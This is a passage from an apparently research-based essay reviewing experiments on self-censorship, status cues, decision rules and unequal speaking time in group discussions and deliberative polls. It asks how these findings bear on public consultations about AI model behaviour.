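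A preliminary survey had shown which answer students considered more socially acceptable on each subject. On all eight sensitive statements that appeared in every wave, public answers were closer to the more acceptable end of the scale. The shifts ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 points on the 0–10 scale, or 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). The largest shift was on whether racial microaggressions are an important problem on campus. An average of the sensitive statements shifted by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, depending on which statement Braghieri left out, and was only just distinguishable from zero. The less sensitive statements showed no detectable shift.

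If answers follow a bell curve and 45% of students privately hold the less acceptable view, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations would reduce the share who express it publicly to 40%. The average survey correlation implies the same figure, but the surveys measured who would keep quiet, whereas these students all answered and some changed what they said. Both could happen in a discussion. If the two effects compounded, the view that 45% hold would make up about 35% of the opinions expressed.

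Braghieri's 2021 working paper reported a larger effect of 0.24 standard deviations from the first wave of 320 students. The estimate roughly halved as the sample grew. A change in campus politics between 2019 and 2023 could explain some of the decline, but first results from small samples often shrink.

In the first wave, students who called themselves moderate or conservative shifted much further than liberals, whose private views were already close to the acceptable ones. The gap between the two groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public, so the public answers alone would have made the students seem to agree more than they did. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a Bocconi University summary of the published study, likewise reports that independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats.

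Braghieri found no evidence in the San Diego data that Democrats moved less because many had already chosen the end of the scale. If that were the reason, the difference between the parties should have been greatest on the statements where most Democrats gave the extreme answer, but the data showed no such pattern.

Students' reasons differed between the private and public groups, as their ratings did. The first wave included an open question about whether students may disrupt a controversial speaker's talk. About 30% of the private group found disruption acceptable, and about 10 percentage points more did in the public group. Answers that mentioned "freedom of speech" were five times as likely to come from the private group. A student who read only the public answers would have met that argument less often, which is the loss that worried Kuran.

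### What public answers still reveal

Distorted answers can still be informative if readers know how to correct them. Everyone knows that letters of recommendation exaggerate, so an employer reads faint praise as a warning. Braghieri built a mathematical model to work out when this kind of correction is possible. In the model, each person chooses the statement with the highest payoff:

payoff = susceptibility × sensitivity × audience × inferred position − cost of misstating

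Susceptibility is how much the person cares about her image. Sensitivity is how touchy the topic is, and audience is the share of people around her who will learn what she said. Both range from 0 to 1. The inferred position is the view listeners will think she really holds, with higher numbers for more acceptable views. The cost of misstating is her discomfort at saying something she does not believe, which grows as the statement moves further from her view.

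Because sensitivity is multiplied by audience, even a large audience will not distort answers to a dull question, and people will answer a touchy question truthfully if nobody will learn their answer. Braghieri also proves that everybody tells the truth as long as sensitivity times audience stays below a threshold.

Above the threshold, what listeners can recover depends on how much people differ in susceptibility. If everyone adds two points to their true rating, a listener can subtract two. But if only half do, a public rating of 7 could mean a private 5 or 7. Braghieri calls this scrambling. Information is also lost when people with different views all give the same safe answer, which is called pooling. Exaggeration makes scrambling worse. In *Silence and Noise* (2026), a survey about opinions on social media, 29% of participants said they amplified their true opinions there.

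In the San Diego analysis, Braghieri assessed how much information the students' public answers had lost by testing how well they predicted whether a student identified as a Democrat and whether the student gave money to Athlete Ally, a group that supports transgender women in women's sports. These facts stood in for the students' private views, which would have been the ideal comparison but which nobody could observe. Students had decided on the donation, which would come out of a possible $100 lottery prize, before they learned whether their answers would be public.

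The accuracy measure is roughly the chance of correctly telling a Democrat from another student by comparing their answers. A coin toss would score 50%. Private answers scored 82% and public answers 75%. For predicting donations, the scores were 83% and 73%. Public answers therefore still predicted what students privately believed and did, but their advantage over a coin toss was between a fifth and a third smaller than that of private answers.

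Orlando gives a larger figure, finding public statements 30 to 50% less informative. It measures this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The two figures are compatible because mutual information falls roughly with the square of a relationship's strength. A relationship that keeps 75% of its strength keeps only about 56% of its mutual information.

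Braghieri then asked 656 other students to guess their peers' private opinions from the public answers. According to Orlando, students tended to take the answers at face value unless something drew their attention to social image. An earlier group at Santa Barbara, who saw two worked examples before guessing, estimated the average distortion fairly well but misjudged which students distorted their answers. Most did not realise that the distortion varied with political ideology, and many thought that men and white students distorted their answers most.

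In a discussion about AI, an organiser who also runs a private questionnaire can correct the average opinion for self-censorship, but the participants have only what they hear. They may know that some people are holding back but not which ones, and they decide what to say next on that basis.

### Commenters, polls and chat rooms

People in an online forum can look for the majority view in earlier comments or in opinion polls. *Polls Versus Commenters* (Nekmat, 2019) tested which has more effect. Nekmat randomly assigned 378 undergraduates in Singapore, all with clear views for or against accepting gay and lesbian people, to versions of an invented news page about a proposed LGBT student group. The page cited polls in which about two-thirds of Singaporeans agreed or disagreed with the participant. The comments below came from ten people using pseudonyms, seven on one side and three on the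 other.

Participants then rated how likely they were to post their own opinion in the forum, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

| | Most commenters agreed with the participant | Most commenters disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Polls agreed with the participant | 3.41 | 2.88 |
| Polls disagreed | 4.31 | 2.76 |

Agreement with the commenters raised the average rating by more than a point, while agreement with the polls had no significant effect on average. But the table shows that the polls did matter in one situation, with participants most willing to post when the commenters agreed with them and the country did not. Nekmat suggests that they wanted to correct the public's opinion and felt safe doing so among allies. Ratings for posting on Facebook followed the same pattern.

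The effect of the commenters is suspiciously large, at close to one standard deviation, or a correlation of about 0.4, compared with an average of 0.10 in the surveys. Nekmat analysed only 298 of the 378 participants, having dropped some who doubted the polls, some who skipped questions, and 37 whose stated willingness to post did not match what they then did. These exclusions came after participants had seen the page, so they could have undone some of the balance that random assignment created. Removing the 37 could also make the effect look stronger. Still, the result gives no reason to think that pseudonyms alone protect people in the minority, since everyone in this forum had one.

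In *Social-Psychological Influences on Opinion Expression in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*, Ho and McLeod (2008) told 352 students at a university in the American Midwest to expect a discussion of same-sex marriage with people who disagreed with them. They randomly assigned 160 students to expect a meeting in person and the other 192 to expect an online chat room. On average, students expecting to meet in person put the chance that they would state their own opinion at 65%, compared with 73% for those expecting the chat room, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations.

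The chat room mainly helped students who said they feared isolation. In person, these students were much less willing to speak than others, but online the difference almost disappeared. Students who were nervous about talking in groups were less willing to speak in both settings. Moving online may therefore reduce the fear of isolation without making shy people more willing to speak.

Ho and McLeod measured only what students predicted they would do, because no discussion took place. To make the prediction more realistic, they gave students a time and place for the discussion and waited until everyone had answered to reveal that it would not happen. Unlike a meeting, a chat room also hides names, faces, voices and signs of status all at once, so the experiment could not show which of these made the difference.

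### Numbers and decision rules

Researchers studying status cannot randomly assign a person's gender or education, but they can assign people to groups and vary who else is in them. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, formed 94 groups of five people, each with zero to five women. The groups had to agree on how to redistribute money that members would earn from a task. Some groups decided by majority vote, while others had to be unanimous. The researchers recorded how long each person spoke and asked members afterwards who had been most influential.

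In most of the mixed groups, women spoke for less than three-quarters as long as men. At exactly three-quarters, two women in a group with three men would do 33% of the talking despite being 40% of the group. Members also tended to see women as less influential. These gaps appeared under some combinations of the number of women and the decision rule, but not others.

| | Few women | Many women |
|---|---|---|
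| Majority rule | Women speak less and have less influence | No gap |
| Unanimity | No gap | Women speak less and have less influence |

Under majority rule, three votes out of five are enough, so three or four men can decide without the women, and everyone knows it. This gives a woman less reason to speak and the men less reason to ask what she thinks. Under unanimity, the group can't finish until she agrees, so the others have to find out what she wants. Members also tend to treat the unanimity rule as a sign that everyone's view counts.

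Requiring unanimity also protects men when they are outnumbered. If a group of four women and one man must be unanimous, the women have to win him over, and he may take up more than his share of the discussion. Women therefore do better under majority rule once they are the majority.

Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Baxter Oliphant later studied the interruptions in these discussions. Women who were outnumbered under majority rule received less encouragement and more hostility when others interrupted them. So the rule affected how the group treated these women as well as how the women behaved.

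Karpowitz and colleagues predicted this pattern, which makes it more convincing. But six possible numbers of women and two rules make twelve combinations, with only about eight groups in each, so a gap that seems to have disappeared may only have become too small to detect. And while the random assignment shows that the number of women and the rule matter, the gap between men and women within a group could partly reflect traits that correlate with gender, such as confidence or interest in the topic.

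### Speaking less and being heeded less

Someone can lack influence because she says little or because others discount what she says. Both happened in the five-person groups, so their effects are hard to separate. Women may have had less influence simply because they spoke for less time.

Jessica Salerno and Liana Peter-Hagene avoided this problem in "One Angry Woman", a 2015 study of mock juries, by changing only who appeared to be speaking. Each of 210 students believed they were discussing a murder case by computer with five other jurors, but the researchers had written all the other jurors' messages. Four of these jurors agreed with the student and one disagreed. The dissenter had either a man's or a woman's name and wrote calmly, angrily or fearfully.

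Students became less confident in their own verdict when an angry man disagreed with them, but more confident when an angry woman disagreed in exactly the same words. The woman spoke as much as the man, so equal speaking time did not give her equal influence. This effect appeared only with anger. Calm and fearful dissenters swayed nobody, whether they had a man's or a woman's name, so the study can't show whether listeners discount a woman's argument when it is persuasive enough to move them.

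In a 1968 experiment, James Moore used education as the sign of status. He asked women at a junior college to judge which of two patterns contained more white. Each worked with a partner she could not see, and learned the partner's supposed answer before making her final choice. Moore told some women that their partner was a Stanford University student and others that their partner was in high school. Those who believed their partner was in high school stuck to their own judgement more often. Attending Stanford is almost no evidence of skill at judging patterns, but it still affected whom the women followed. Expectation states theory predicts this effect when nothing shows that a status cue is irrelevant.

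### Telling fear from deference

Moore's participants had little reason to fear criticism from someone they never met, so their behaviour looks like deference. The students in Braghieri's experiment did not see anyone else's answers before giving their own, so they had no better-qualified person to defer to, and concern about their image is a much more likely explanation. The two experiments show that deference and concern about image can each operate without the other.

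In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, male students judged the length of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. Students who answered aloud went along with the actors about 37% of the time. When students could write their answers privately, conformity fell by about two-thirds. Fear of standing out therefore seems to explain most of the conformity, and students' honest doubt about their own eyes could explain the rest. The balance might be different for a question of values, where nobody can check the answer by measuring.

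Fear can also lead people to support opinions they don't hold, rather than just stay silent. Haug, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting opinions to fit in*, presented 164 members of social media communities with scenarios about immigration, a presidential election and COVID-19. People who feared isolation in a given scenario were more likely to support the community's opinion against their own. This momentary fear mattered more than a lasting tendency to fear isolation. Haug and colleagues did not randomly assign fear, so the link is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. If the link is causal, that helps organisers, because they can change a situation much more easily than a personality.

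Neither explanation fully accounts for the results from the five-person groups. Switching from majority rule to unanimity does not hide anyone's identity or give the group new information about who is competent. If women had spoken less purely because everyone expected men to know better, the gap should have been similar under both rules. Under majority rule, an outnumbered woman may have kept quiet because she expected to lose the vote whatever she said. This adds a fifth possible cause of silence, a sense that speaking is pointless. Someone silent for this reason would give her original view in a private questionnaire, as a frightened person would, but anonymity would do little to make her speak.

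### Which results carry over to AI questions

None of these experiments asked how an AI model should behave. In Braghieri's study, students largely agreed about which answer was socially acceptable on sensitive topics such as reparations or microaggressions. On less sensitive topics, such as tariffs or whether to keep the one-cent coin, many saw no difference in acceptability, and an audience had no detectable effect. If people were asked about AI, an audience would therefore probably affect answers about the anti-immigration leaflet more than answers about how readily a chatbot should admit uncertainty.

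The samples are a bigger problem. Most participants were students, and Santa Barbara is among the most liberal fifth of American colleges in a ranking that Braghieri cites. On such a campus, people with unpopular views all have reason to shift their answers in the same direction. A national sample might contain conservatives who expect a liberal audience and liberals who expect a conservative one. Their distortions could cancel out in the average, so an organiser who compared only the public and private averages would miss that individual answers had become much less informative.

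Participants in most of these studies were strangers to one another, as people recruited for a public input process usually are, which makes the findings more likely to transfer. But the sessions were short, and assemblies last for days. Over that time, people might learn who is competent and stop relying on gender or education, or their early habits might harden. One experiment suggests that time alone doesn't stop people from relying on gender. For "Strength in Numbers?" (2024), Karpowitz, O'Connell, Preece and Stoddard randomly assigned accounting students to teams that worked together during a course. Women still had less influence in teams with a male majority than in teams with a female majority.

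Gender may also have mattered more in a discussion of redistribution than it would in a discussion of chatbots. Women tend to favour somewhat more redistribution than men, so a woman in a group with four men may have expected to be alone in her opinion. On a question where men and women hold similar views, more of the group would agree with her, and she would have less reason to think that speaking was pointless. On a question about sexual content or harassment, gender could easily matter as much as it did for redistribution.

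The findings on visible comments and on names are the most likely to hold in an online forum on model behaviour. The Singapore experiment suggests that fewer participants will post if they see several replies in a row opposing their view just above the box where they type. Braghieri's results suggest that some will also alter what they write on sensitive subjects if their account shows their real name, or if they believe other participants can trace their answers. Profile photos, job titles and university names would restore the status cues that text can hide.

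The findings on decision rules apply only if the forum has to reach a decision. Five people who must vote on one recommendation for a model specification are in much the same position as the groups that Karpowitz and colleagues studied. Hundreds of people who vote separately on statements in Polis are not, because no majority can end the discussion and no individual has a veto. The opinion map in Polis is harder to classify because it presents numbers, as a poll does, but those numbers describe the people taking part, as the comments in Nekmat's forum do. The map may hardly affect participants if they think it shows the country's opinion, but if they think it shows the opinions of the people taking part, those in the smaller cluster may well go quiet.

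## What deliberative polls show about unequal voice and influence

The five-person groups that Karpowitz and colleagues studied had no moderator and had to reach a decision. Deliberative polls have moderators, and participants give their final answers privately. Supporters believe these features keep confident, well-educated people from dominating. Critics such as Fraser and Sanders expected status differences to persist in any discussion, however polite. Organisers ask the same questions before and after the discussion, so researchers can check whose opinions each group moved towards.

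### A score for domination

Luskin, Sood and colleagues carried out the largest check of this kind in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022). They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and compared advantaged participants with the rest by gender, education and income. They counted men as advantaged, along with people whose education or income was above the median for their poll. In a further comparison, they counted only people with all three advantages as advantaged.

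Their score for domination, D, is the change in a group's average opinion. It is positive if the average moved towards the advantaged members' starting average, and negative if it moved away:

D = (final group mean − starting group mean) × R

R is +1 if the advantaged members started above the group mean and −1 if they started below it.

Suppose a group of ten rates the proposal that a chatbot should write political leaflets on request. The five graduates start at an average of 0.70 and the five non-graduates at 0.50, so the group mean is 0.60. If the group ends at 0.63, D is +0.03, and if it ends at 0.58, D is −0.02. Either score could result from different events inside the group.

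| What happens | Non-graduates (start at 0.50) | Graduates (start at 0.70) | Group (starts at 0.60) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates give more ground | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | +0.03 |
| Graduates give more ground | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| They meet halfway | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| An expert persuades everyone equally | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.63 | +0.03 |

In the last row, D is positive even though nobody deferred to anyone, because the expert's evidence happened to favour the graduates' side. Luskin and colleagues use "domination" to mean only the change in opinion, whatever caused it. A clearly positive average across many groups would therefore need explaining, but it would not prove that less advantaged members had deferred.

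### Results from 21 polls

The study covered polls held between 1994 and 2009 in Britain, the United States, Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union, on topics from crime to the monarchy. Luskin and colleagues count 372 small groups with 5,736 participants. Most groups discussed several policy questions, which gave 2,601 group-question pairs.

| Advantaged members | Pairs in which the group moved towards them | Average D |
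|---|---|---|
| Men | 46.4% | +0.008 |
| Better educated | 44.7% | −0.013 |
| Higher income | 48.5% | 0.000 |
| All three | 46.6% | −0.015 |

Groups moved away from their advantaged members slightly more often than towards them. The average movement towards men was still positive, because groups moved a little further when they moved towards the men. These are tiny amounts. In a group of 15, a D of 0.008 means that everyone's changes add up to 0.12, about half the change from one person moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" on a five-point scale.

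Luskin and colleagues also tested two other common fears about group discussion: that members converge on a single opinion, and that groups become more extreme. The spread of opinion shrank in 59.5% of pairs, but only by 0.013 on average, less than if two people in a group of 20 each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Groups became more extreme in 45.4% of pairs, and the average movement was slightly towards neutral.

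People did change their opinions. The average answer changed by 0.20, nearly one step on a five-point scale, and the average group mean by 0.09. Some of that is the normal variation when people answer the same question twice, but plenty of movement remains to be explained. In any single pair, D is the change in the group mean with a sign attached. So a typical group moved by roughly 0.09, and the direction had little to do with where its advantaged members had started.

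Advantaged and less advantaged members also moved towards each other. On education, for example, the better educated moved 0.057 towards the rest, who moved 0.023 towards them. Luskin and colleagues infer that each side pulled the other towards it. They may be partly right, but chance would produce the same pattern. If the better-educated members of a small group happen to give unusually high answers on the first questionnaire, their second answers will probably be lower even if nobody talks to them. D largely avoids this problem because the chance movements of the two sides tend to cancel out in the group's average.

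### How large D could have been

If advantaged and less advantaged members start with similar opinions, D will be small even if everyone defers to the advantaged, because the group has little distance to move. So an average of 0.008, on a scale where D could in principle approach 1, does not by itself show that the advantaged had little influence.

A rough calculation gives a fairer benchmark for D. It assumes groups of 15, with about half the members advantaged and a standard deviation of 0.245, which Luskin and colleagues describe as middling. Even if advantage had nothing to do with opinion, the advantaged members' average would differ from the group's by about 0.05 by chance. If everyone adopted the advantaged members' average view, D would be about 0.05.

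By this measure, the estimated pull towards men is about a sixth of what complete domination would produce, and the top of its margin of error, roughly 0.016, is about a third. For education, even the top of the margin is below zero. The 21 polls therefore rule out the possibility that groups simply adopt the views of their advantaged members. They don't rule out a modest average pull towards men, although groups moved towards the men less than half the time, which is evidence against it.

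### Who talked in "Shaping Our Future"

D does not account for who did the talking. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, studied both speech and influence, using transcripts and questionnaires from a 2021 poll called "Shaping Our Future". Over two days, 664 young Americans met online in groups of about ten. They discussed electoral reform on the first day, and a proposed Civilian Climate Corps and economic inequality on the second. Most came from 35 colleges and universities, and the organisers did not select them at random, so they do not represent young Americans in general. Software moderated the groups and logged how long each person spoke.

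After allowing for race and education, Kim found that men spoke for 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke for 22% longer than others on the first day and 27% longer on the second. People who had a bachelor's degree, or were studying beyond one, spoke for 30% longer than those still working towards one on the first day and 54% longer on the second. These gaps multiply in Kim's model, so among people who spoke at all on the second day, a woman of colour studying for a bachelor's degree would speak for about two and a half minutes and a White man with more education for about seven.

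On the first day, 61 of the 589 participants never spoke, and on the second day, 39 of 544 never spoke. Participants educated below bachelor's level had nearly four times the odds of staying silent on the first day. But those who spoke on the second day did so for 26% longer than the bachelor's students. An organiser who looked only at the average speaking time of less-educated participants could therefore miss the silent ones, because those who spoke at length would raise the average.

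Men also made more arguments, as counted by a program that picks out statements giving a reason for or against a proposal. They made 19% more than women on the first day and 33% more on the second, which were smaller gaps than those in speaking time. Although these averages differ a good deal, gender, race and education together explained only 2 to 3% of the variation in how long people spoke, and many women spoke longer than many men.

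Opinions did not clearly move towards those of the people who talked more. Kim measured domination much as Luskin and colleagues had, using eleven definitions of who was advantaged. Groups moved towards the views of their advantaged members in 48% to 58% of pairs, depending on the definition.

### How firm these figures are

Kim's margins of error for speaking time are far too narrow. The analysis used a Poisson model, which suits counts of independent events such as phone calls per hour. Seconds of speech are not independent, since someone who has talked for ten seconds is very likely to talk for an eleventh. The model also assumes that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average, so an average of 208 seconds implies a standard deviation of about 14 seconds, but the actual standard deviation was 203 seconds.

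Kim's model handles people who never spoke separately, but even among those who did, the variance was about 175 times what a Poisson model assumes, so the margins of error should be roughly 13 times wider. Kim reports that men spoke between 33% and 36% longer than women on the first day. A more realistic range is about 15% to 55% for the first day and about 30% to 80% for the second. The gender gap remains after this correction, but some smaller findings do not, such as the finding that less-educated speakers spoke 5% longer than bachelor's students on the first day.

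The domination figures need similar care. Groups moved towards their men's starting view in 248 of 448 pairs, or 55%. If every pair were independent, like a coin toss, that would be about 2.3 standard errors above half, which researchers would usually call significant. Men with more than an associate's degree gave an even stronger result, at 249 of 441 pairs, or 2.7 standard errors. (Kim's table seems to have swapped this count with that of another row.)

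But Kim made eleven comparisons. If they were independent and only chance were at work, at least one would land 2.3 or more standard errors from half about 23% of the time. The comparisons overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, but neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for eleven tests.

The pairs are not independent either. A group that follows its men on one topic may well follow them on the next. If the results within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the excess over half would fall from 2.3 standard errors to about 1.8. Each topic was also discussed by between 50 and 60 groups that had read the same briefing and heard the same experts. If men started out keener on a proposal and an expert made everybody keener, most groups would count as dominated on that topic even though the men had influenced nobody. With only eight topics, one or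 two such coincidences could account for the whole excess. Luskin and colleagues allowed for this by treating all the groups that discussed a question as a cluster when they calculated their margins of error.

The two studies also found opposite patterns on gender. Groups moved towards men's views in 55% of pairs in 2021 and in 46% across the earlier polls. The 2021 participants were younger and had no human moderator. Either could explain the difference, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

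Kim then looked for influence on individuals. Kim identified the most expressive quarter of each group, judged by speaking time, turns, arguments and formal language, and measured how far each participant's starting opinion was from theirs. If vocal members influence others, people who start further from them should move further towards them. People did so on ranked-choice voting. On whether the climate corps should give priority to vulnerable communities, the effect had the opposite sign. The other six items showed no clear effect.

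Kim's model lets the effect differ by gender, race and education, so each of these eight headline estimates applies only to the reference group, women of colour studying for a bachelor's degree. Less-educated participants followed the vocal members more than this group did on a regional minimum income and on a wealth tax, and less on funding the climate corps. The wealth-tax result is the best supported, at about 3.7 standard errors from zero, and would remain significant after correcting for all 32 comparisons of this type. Kim is right that vocal members did not sway others consistently, but on at least one question about money, people with less education seem to have given more weight to whoever talked most.

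### Speech in earlier polls

Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, found more equal discussions in five American polls from the early 2000s. The five polls, four of them online, had 1,474 participants in 99 groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, number of statements or number of words. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. People who talked more had no detectable extra influence on how others changed their minds.

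Siu could match speech to individuals in only two of the five polls, because the other transcripts did not identify the speakers. Only one of those two polls had income data. The essay's general statements about speech in five polls therefore rest on much less evidence than a reader would expect from its headline numbers.

Siu measured changes of opinion in all five polls. On average, 51.5% of groups moved towards the men's view, 54.2% towards the view of the better educated, 52.6% towards that of higher earners and 48.4% towards that of white participants. The figure for education varied most, from 45% in one poll to 71% in another. With about 20 groups in a typical poll, 71% is nearly two standard errors above half. A gap that large is unsurprising for the most extreme of 20 figures (four comparisons in each of five polls), but it could also mean that the better educated swayed the groups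 on that topic.

Siu also found that groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, and suggested that people whose position already gives their words weight may feel less need to justify them. But Siu compared whole groups, so the result can't show whether the educated members themselves gave fewer reasons or whether others in their groups did.

The 2009 EuroPolis poll brought 348 people from across the European Union to Brussels to discuss migration and climate change through live interpreters. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, coded all 944 speeches on migration in 13 of the 25 groups. They scored whether speakers justified their claims, appealed to the common good, respected other people's arguments, respected migrants and asked questions, and they also recorded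 personal stories. A participant met a standard by reaching its higher level at least once in the discussion.

Some participants met all the standards, and opinions changed more often when speakers gave well-reasoned arguments. But working-class participants were less likely to contribute at a high standard. According to Kim, they justified their claims well enough and lost marks mainly for not mentioning the global economy, since mentioning it counted as concern for the common good. The coding scheme gave its lowest marks for the common good to speakers who appealed only to their own country's interests, or to no wider interest. A builder who described what migration had done to wages on local sites could therefore score below a manager who spoke of Europe's labour needs. Young complained that people in a comfortable position mistake their own perspective for the general one, and the researchers'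 measure may have a similar bias. Either way, a hurried summariser might also favour the manager's contribution over the builder's.

These studies overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. Judging by topics and dates, all five of Siu's polls are among the 21 that Luskin and colleagues analysed, and EuroPolis certainly is. (Their totals for groups and participants omit EuroPolis, apparently by mistake, although their 2,601 pairs include it. Including EuroPolis, the study covers 397 groups and 6,084 people.) Of the polls discussed here, only Kim's is from outside that set.

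### Why unequal speech may barely move opinion

Groups may respond to what they hear, but men's extra speaking time affects the balance of a discussion only to the extent that men and women disagree. This could explain why Kim found no drift in opinion towards the men, even though they spoke 50% longer than women.

Suppose a group has equal numbers of men and women, and 65% of the men and 45% of the women think the chatbot should write the political leaflets. Overall support is 55%. If everyone argues for their own view and the men speak for 54% longer than the women, 57% of what the group hears will be in favour, so the large gap in speaking time adds only two percentage points. If 52% of the men and 48% of the women are in favour, it adds less than half a point.

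Participants in a deliberative poll also learn from the briefing papers and the experts' answers, which no group member controls, and this further weakens the link between talking and influence. Disagreement among talkative people weakens it too. Two confident men who disagree may use up the discussion time without much changing the group's views.

The underrepresented views are those found mostly among quieter people. If 20% of the women but only 2% of the men in an evenly split group have had a chatbot respond badly to a description of harassment, people with that experience would make up 11% of the group but do only 9% of the talking. In a group of ten, that may be one woman, and if she never speaks, the group hears nothing about the experience. That loss won't show up in an average over thousands of pairs.

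### Where leaders did sway the group

Discussion is not always so even. In 2004 São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state that expected to earn money from oil, held a national forum on how to spend it. Citizens met in groups across the country, and the organisers assigned the discussion leaders at random. A 2006 study by Macartan Humphreys, William Masters and Martin Sandbu used this to measure how far a group's conclusions depended on who led it. The leaders accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes between meetings. Random assignment makes this strong evidence of influence, because leaders could not choose groups that already agreed with them. Kim describes the discussions as unstructured and the leaders as well educated compared with the people they swayed.

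The leader in the São Tomé forum had an official role, whereas the advantaged members in the deliberative polls were ordinary participants. The official role in a deliberative poll belongs to a moderator, who is trained to draw out other people's opinions. The São Tomé groups also gave collective answers, which a leader can shape by proposing a wording or announcing that everyone seems to agree. Participants in a deliberative poll each fill in their own questionnaire, so nobody has to accept the moderator's view of what the group thinks. D would not detect a persuasive moderator anyway, because it measures only movement towards advantaged participants.

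Juries also have to reach a joint result. Siu reviews older research on juries in which men, better-educated people and those with higher incomes talked more, and the foreperson was almost always a man.

Luskin and colleagues credit three features of deliberative polls for their low levels of domination. Participants don't have to reach a decision or a consensus. Moderators firmly discourage them from announcing their final positions or voting by show of hands, and steer them towards discussing the likely consequences of each policy. Organisers recruit a random sample and assign people to groups at random, so most groups contain a mix of views. Siu also credits balanced briefing papers, experts from both sides, and the shared task of writing questions for them, which lets people work together before they confront one another.

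All of this is plausible and fits the laboratory finding that a group's decision rule affects who speaks. But nearly all the polls share these features, so comparing the polls cannot show which feature matters, or whether any does. Luskin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on individual features. An organiser who keeps the moderators but adds a final vote by show of hands cannot assume that the results of the 21 polls still apply.

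### What an average near zero can hide

D compares a group's opinion before and after the discussion, so it doesn't measure how the outcome would have differed if everyone had spoken. Suppose the group of ten starts at 0.60 on political leaflets, and one member without a degree knows from her job at a print shop how campaigns use misleading leaflets. If she had explained this, the group would have ended at 0.50. She stays quiet, the group ends at 0.60, and D is zero.

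A participant may stay quiet because she feels that the subject is not for people like her. In *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics*, Ballangé (2025) studied this withdrawal in the European Citizens' Panels of 2021 and 2022. Ballangé argues that regional and transnational events often amplify inequalities of education, gender and social background, especially when organisers ask people about complex subjects. For most people, how AI models should behave is a complex subject, and public exercises on it have also crossed national borders.

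D is even less informative about fear. Someone who hides her opinion from the group, or pretends to agree with everyone else, but then answers the final questionnaire honestly has not changed her answer, so she adds nothing to D. A deliberative poll with widespread self-censorship could therefore still have a D of zero.

Opposite effects can also cancel. The better educated might dominate on technical questions and lose ground on questions about daily life, leaving an average near zero. Luskin and colleagues found that the scores of individual pairs clustered tightly around an average near zero, and they leave the causes of the remaining differences for later research. Under their theory, effects can also cancel within a single discussion. They suppose that each person has a "full-consideration" attitude, the one she would hold with unlimited information and time to think. Social inequality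 may have pulled people's opinions away from that attitude and towards the opinions of the advantaged before they arrived. Good discussion would then move them back, giving a negative D, while social pressure in the room pushed the other way. If each effect changed D by 0.03, D would be zero despite a serious problem in the group.

Nobody knows what D ought to be, because the attitudes people would hold after full consideration can't be observed. Luskin and colleagues expect honest weighing of arguments to move groups towards the views of the advantaged about half the time, but this assumes that the outside forces pulling opinion in each direction are about equal, which they call the "safest guess". A result near half fits both their account of healthy discussion and a mixture of correction and pressure.

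The choice of categories is another limit. Half of all participants have above-median education, and most of them don't dominate the discussion. The influential person in a discussion about AI might be the only software engineer in the group, whose opinions need not match those of the other graduates. A score based on gender, education and income would miss her influence almost entirely. Kim's test of the most expressive members comes closer to measuring it, but the most talkative members aren't necessarily the most expert.

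Several of these researchers have ties to the method. Fishkin, who invented it, and Luskin, who has worked on deliberative polls with him for decades, both co-wrote the main study. Siu was deputy director of the Stanford centre that runs the polls, and Kim is at Stanford and used data supplied by its Deliberative Democracy Lab. These ties don't make the numbers wrong. Luskin and colleagues have published their data, and Kim reported unequal speech, which reflects poorly on the format. But many of the judgements, such as what counts as a large effect, are matters of interpretation, and researchers with no stake in the method might have made them differently. Gerber and colleagues, who worked mainly at Swiss and German universities, put more emphasis on inequality, though they also found much to admire.

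### The defenders' reply

Supporters of deliberative polls can rebut part of this criticism by pointing out that the final questionnaire is anonymous, so participants gain nothing by pretending to agree with the people they have just met. If an organiser uses only the questionnaire results, fear of speaking up matters less, because it can distort those results only by keeping participants from hearing some arguments.

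People can defer to others even when they answer anonymously. But if deference were common and strong, groups should have moved towards their better-educated members more often than away from them, and across the 21 polls they did not. Opposite effects could still have cancelled out, but the correction and the pressure would have to be nearly equal in size for education, for income and for gender, which would be quite a coincidence.

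Defenders also argue that being persuaded by a better argument is not a distortion, whoever makes it. Gerber and colleagues agree, as long as advantaged participants also listen and are willing to change their minds. They add that only an analysis of many events could show whether advantaged people regularly impose their views. The analysis of the 21 polls found no such pattern.

However, the argument that movement towards the advantaged can be a sign of good reasoning also applies in reverse. When the less advantaged have the better case, perhaps because they know more about how a rule would affect them, a fair discussion should move the group away from the advantaged and produce a negative D. A score of zero would then mean that the group had not taken in what the less advantaged knew.

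How much unequal voice matters depends on which results the organiser uses. An AI company that takes only the average private answers from a well-run deliberative poll has decent evidence that advantaged participants did not dictate them. If it also takes reasons, examples and wording from the transcripts for a model specification, it is relying on what people said in the discussions. In "Shaping Our Future", men did more of the talking than women, and one participant in ten said nothing on the first day.

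## How truthful anonymous survey answers are

People give false answers even when no other participant will see them, yet researchers in Braghieri's experiment and in deliberative polls treat the private questionnaire as the record of what people really think. Someone who didn't vote may still tick "voted" on an anonymous web form. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to know what each respondent actually did, for example from a tax file or an electoral register.

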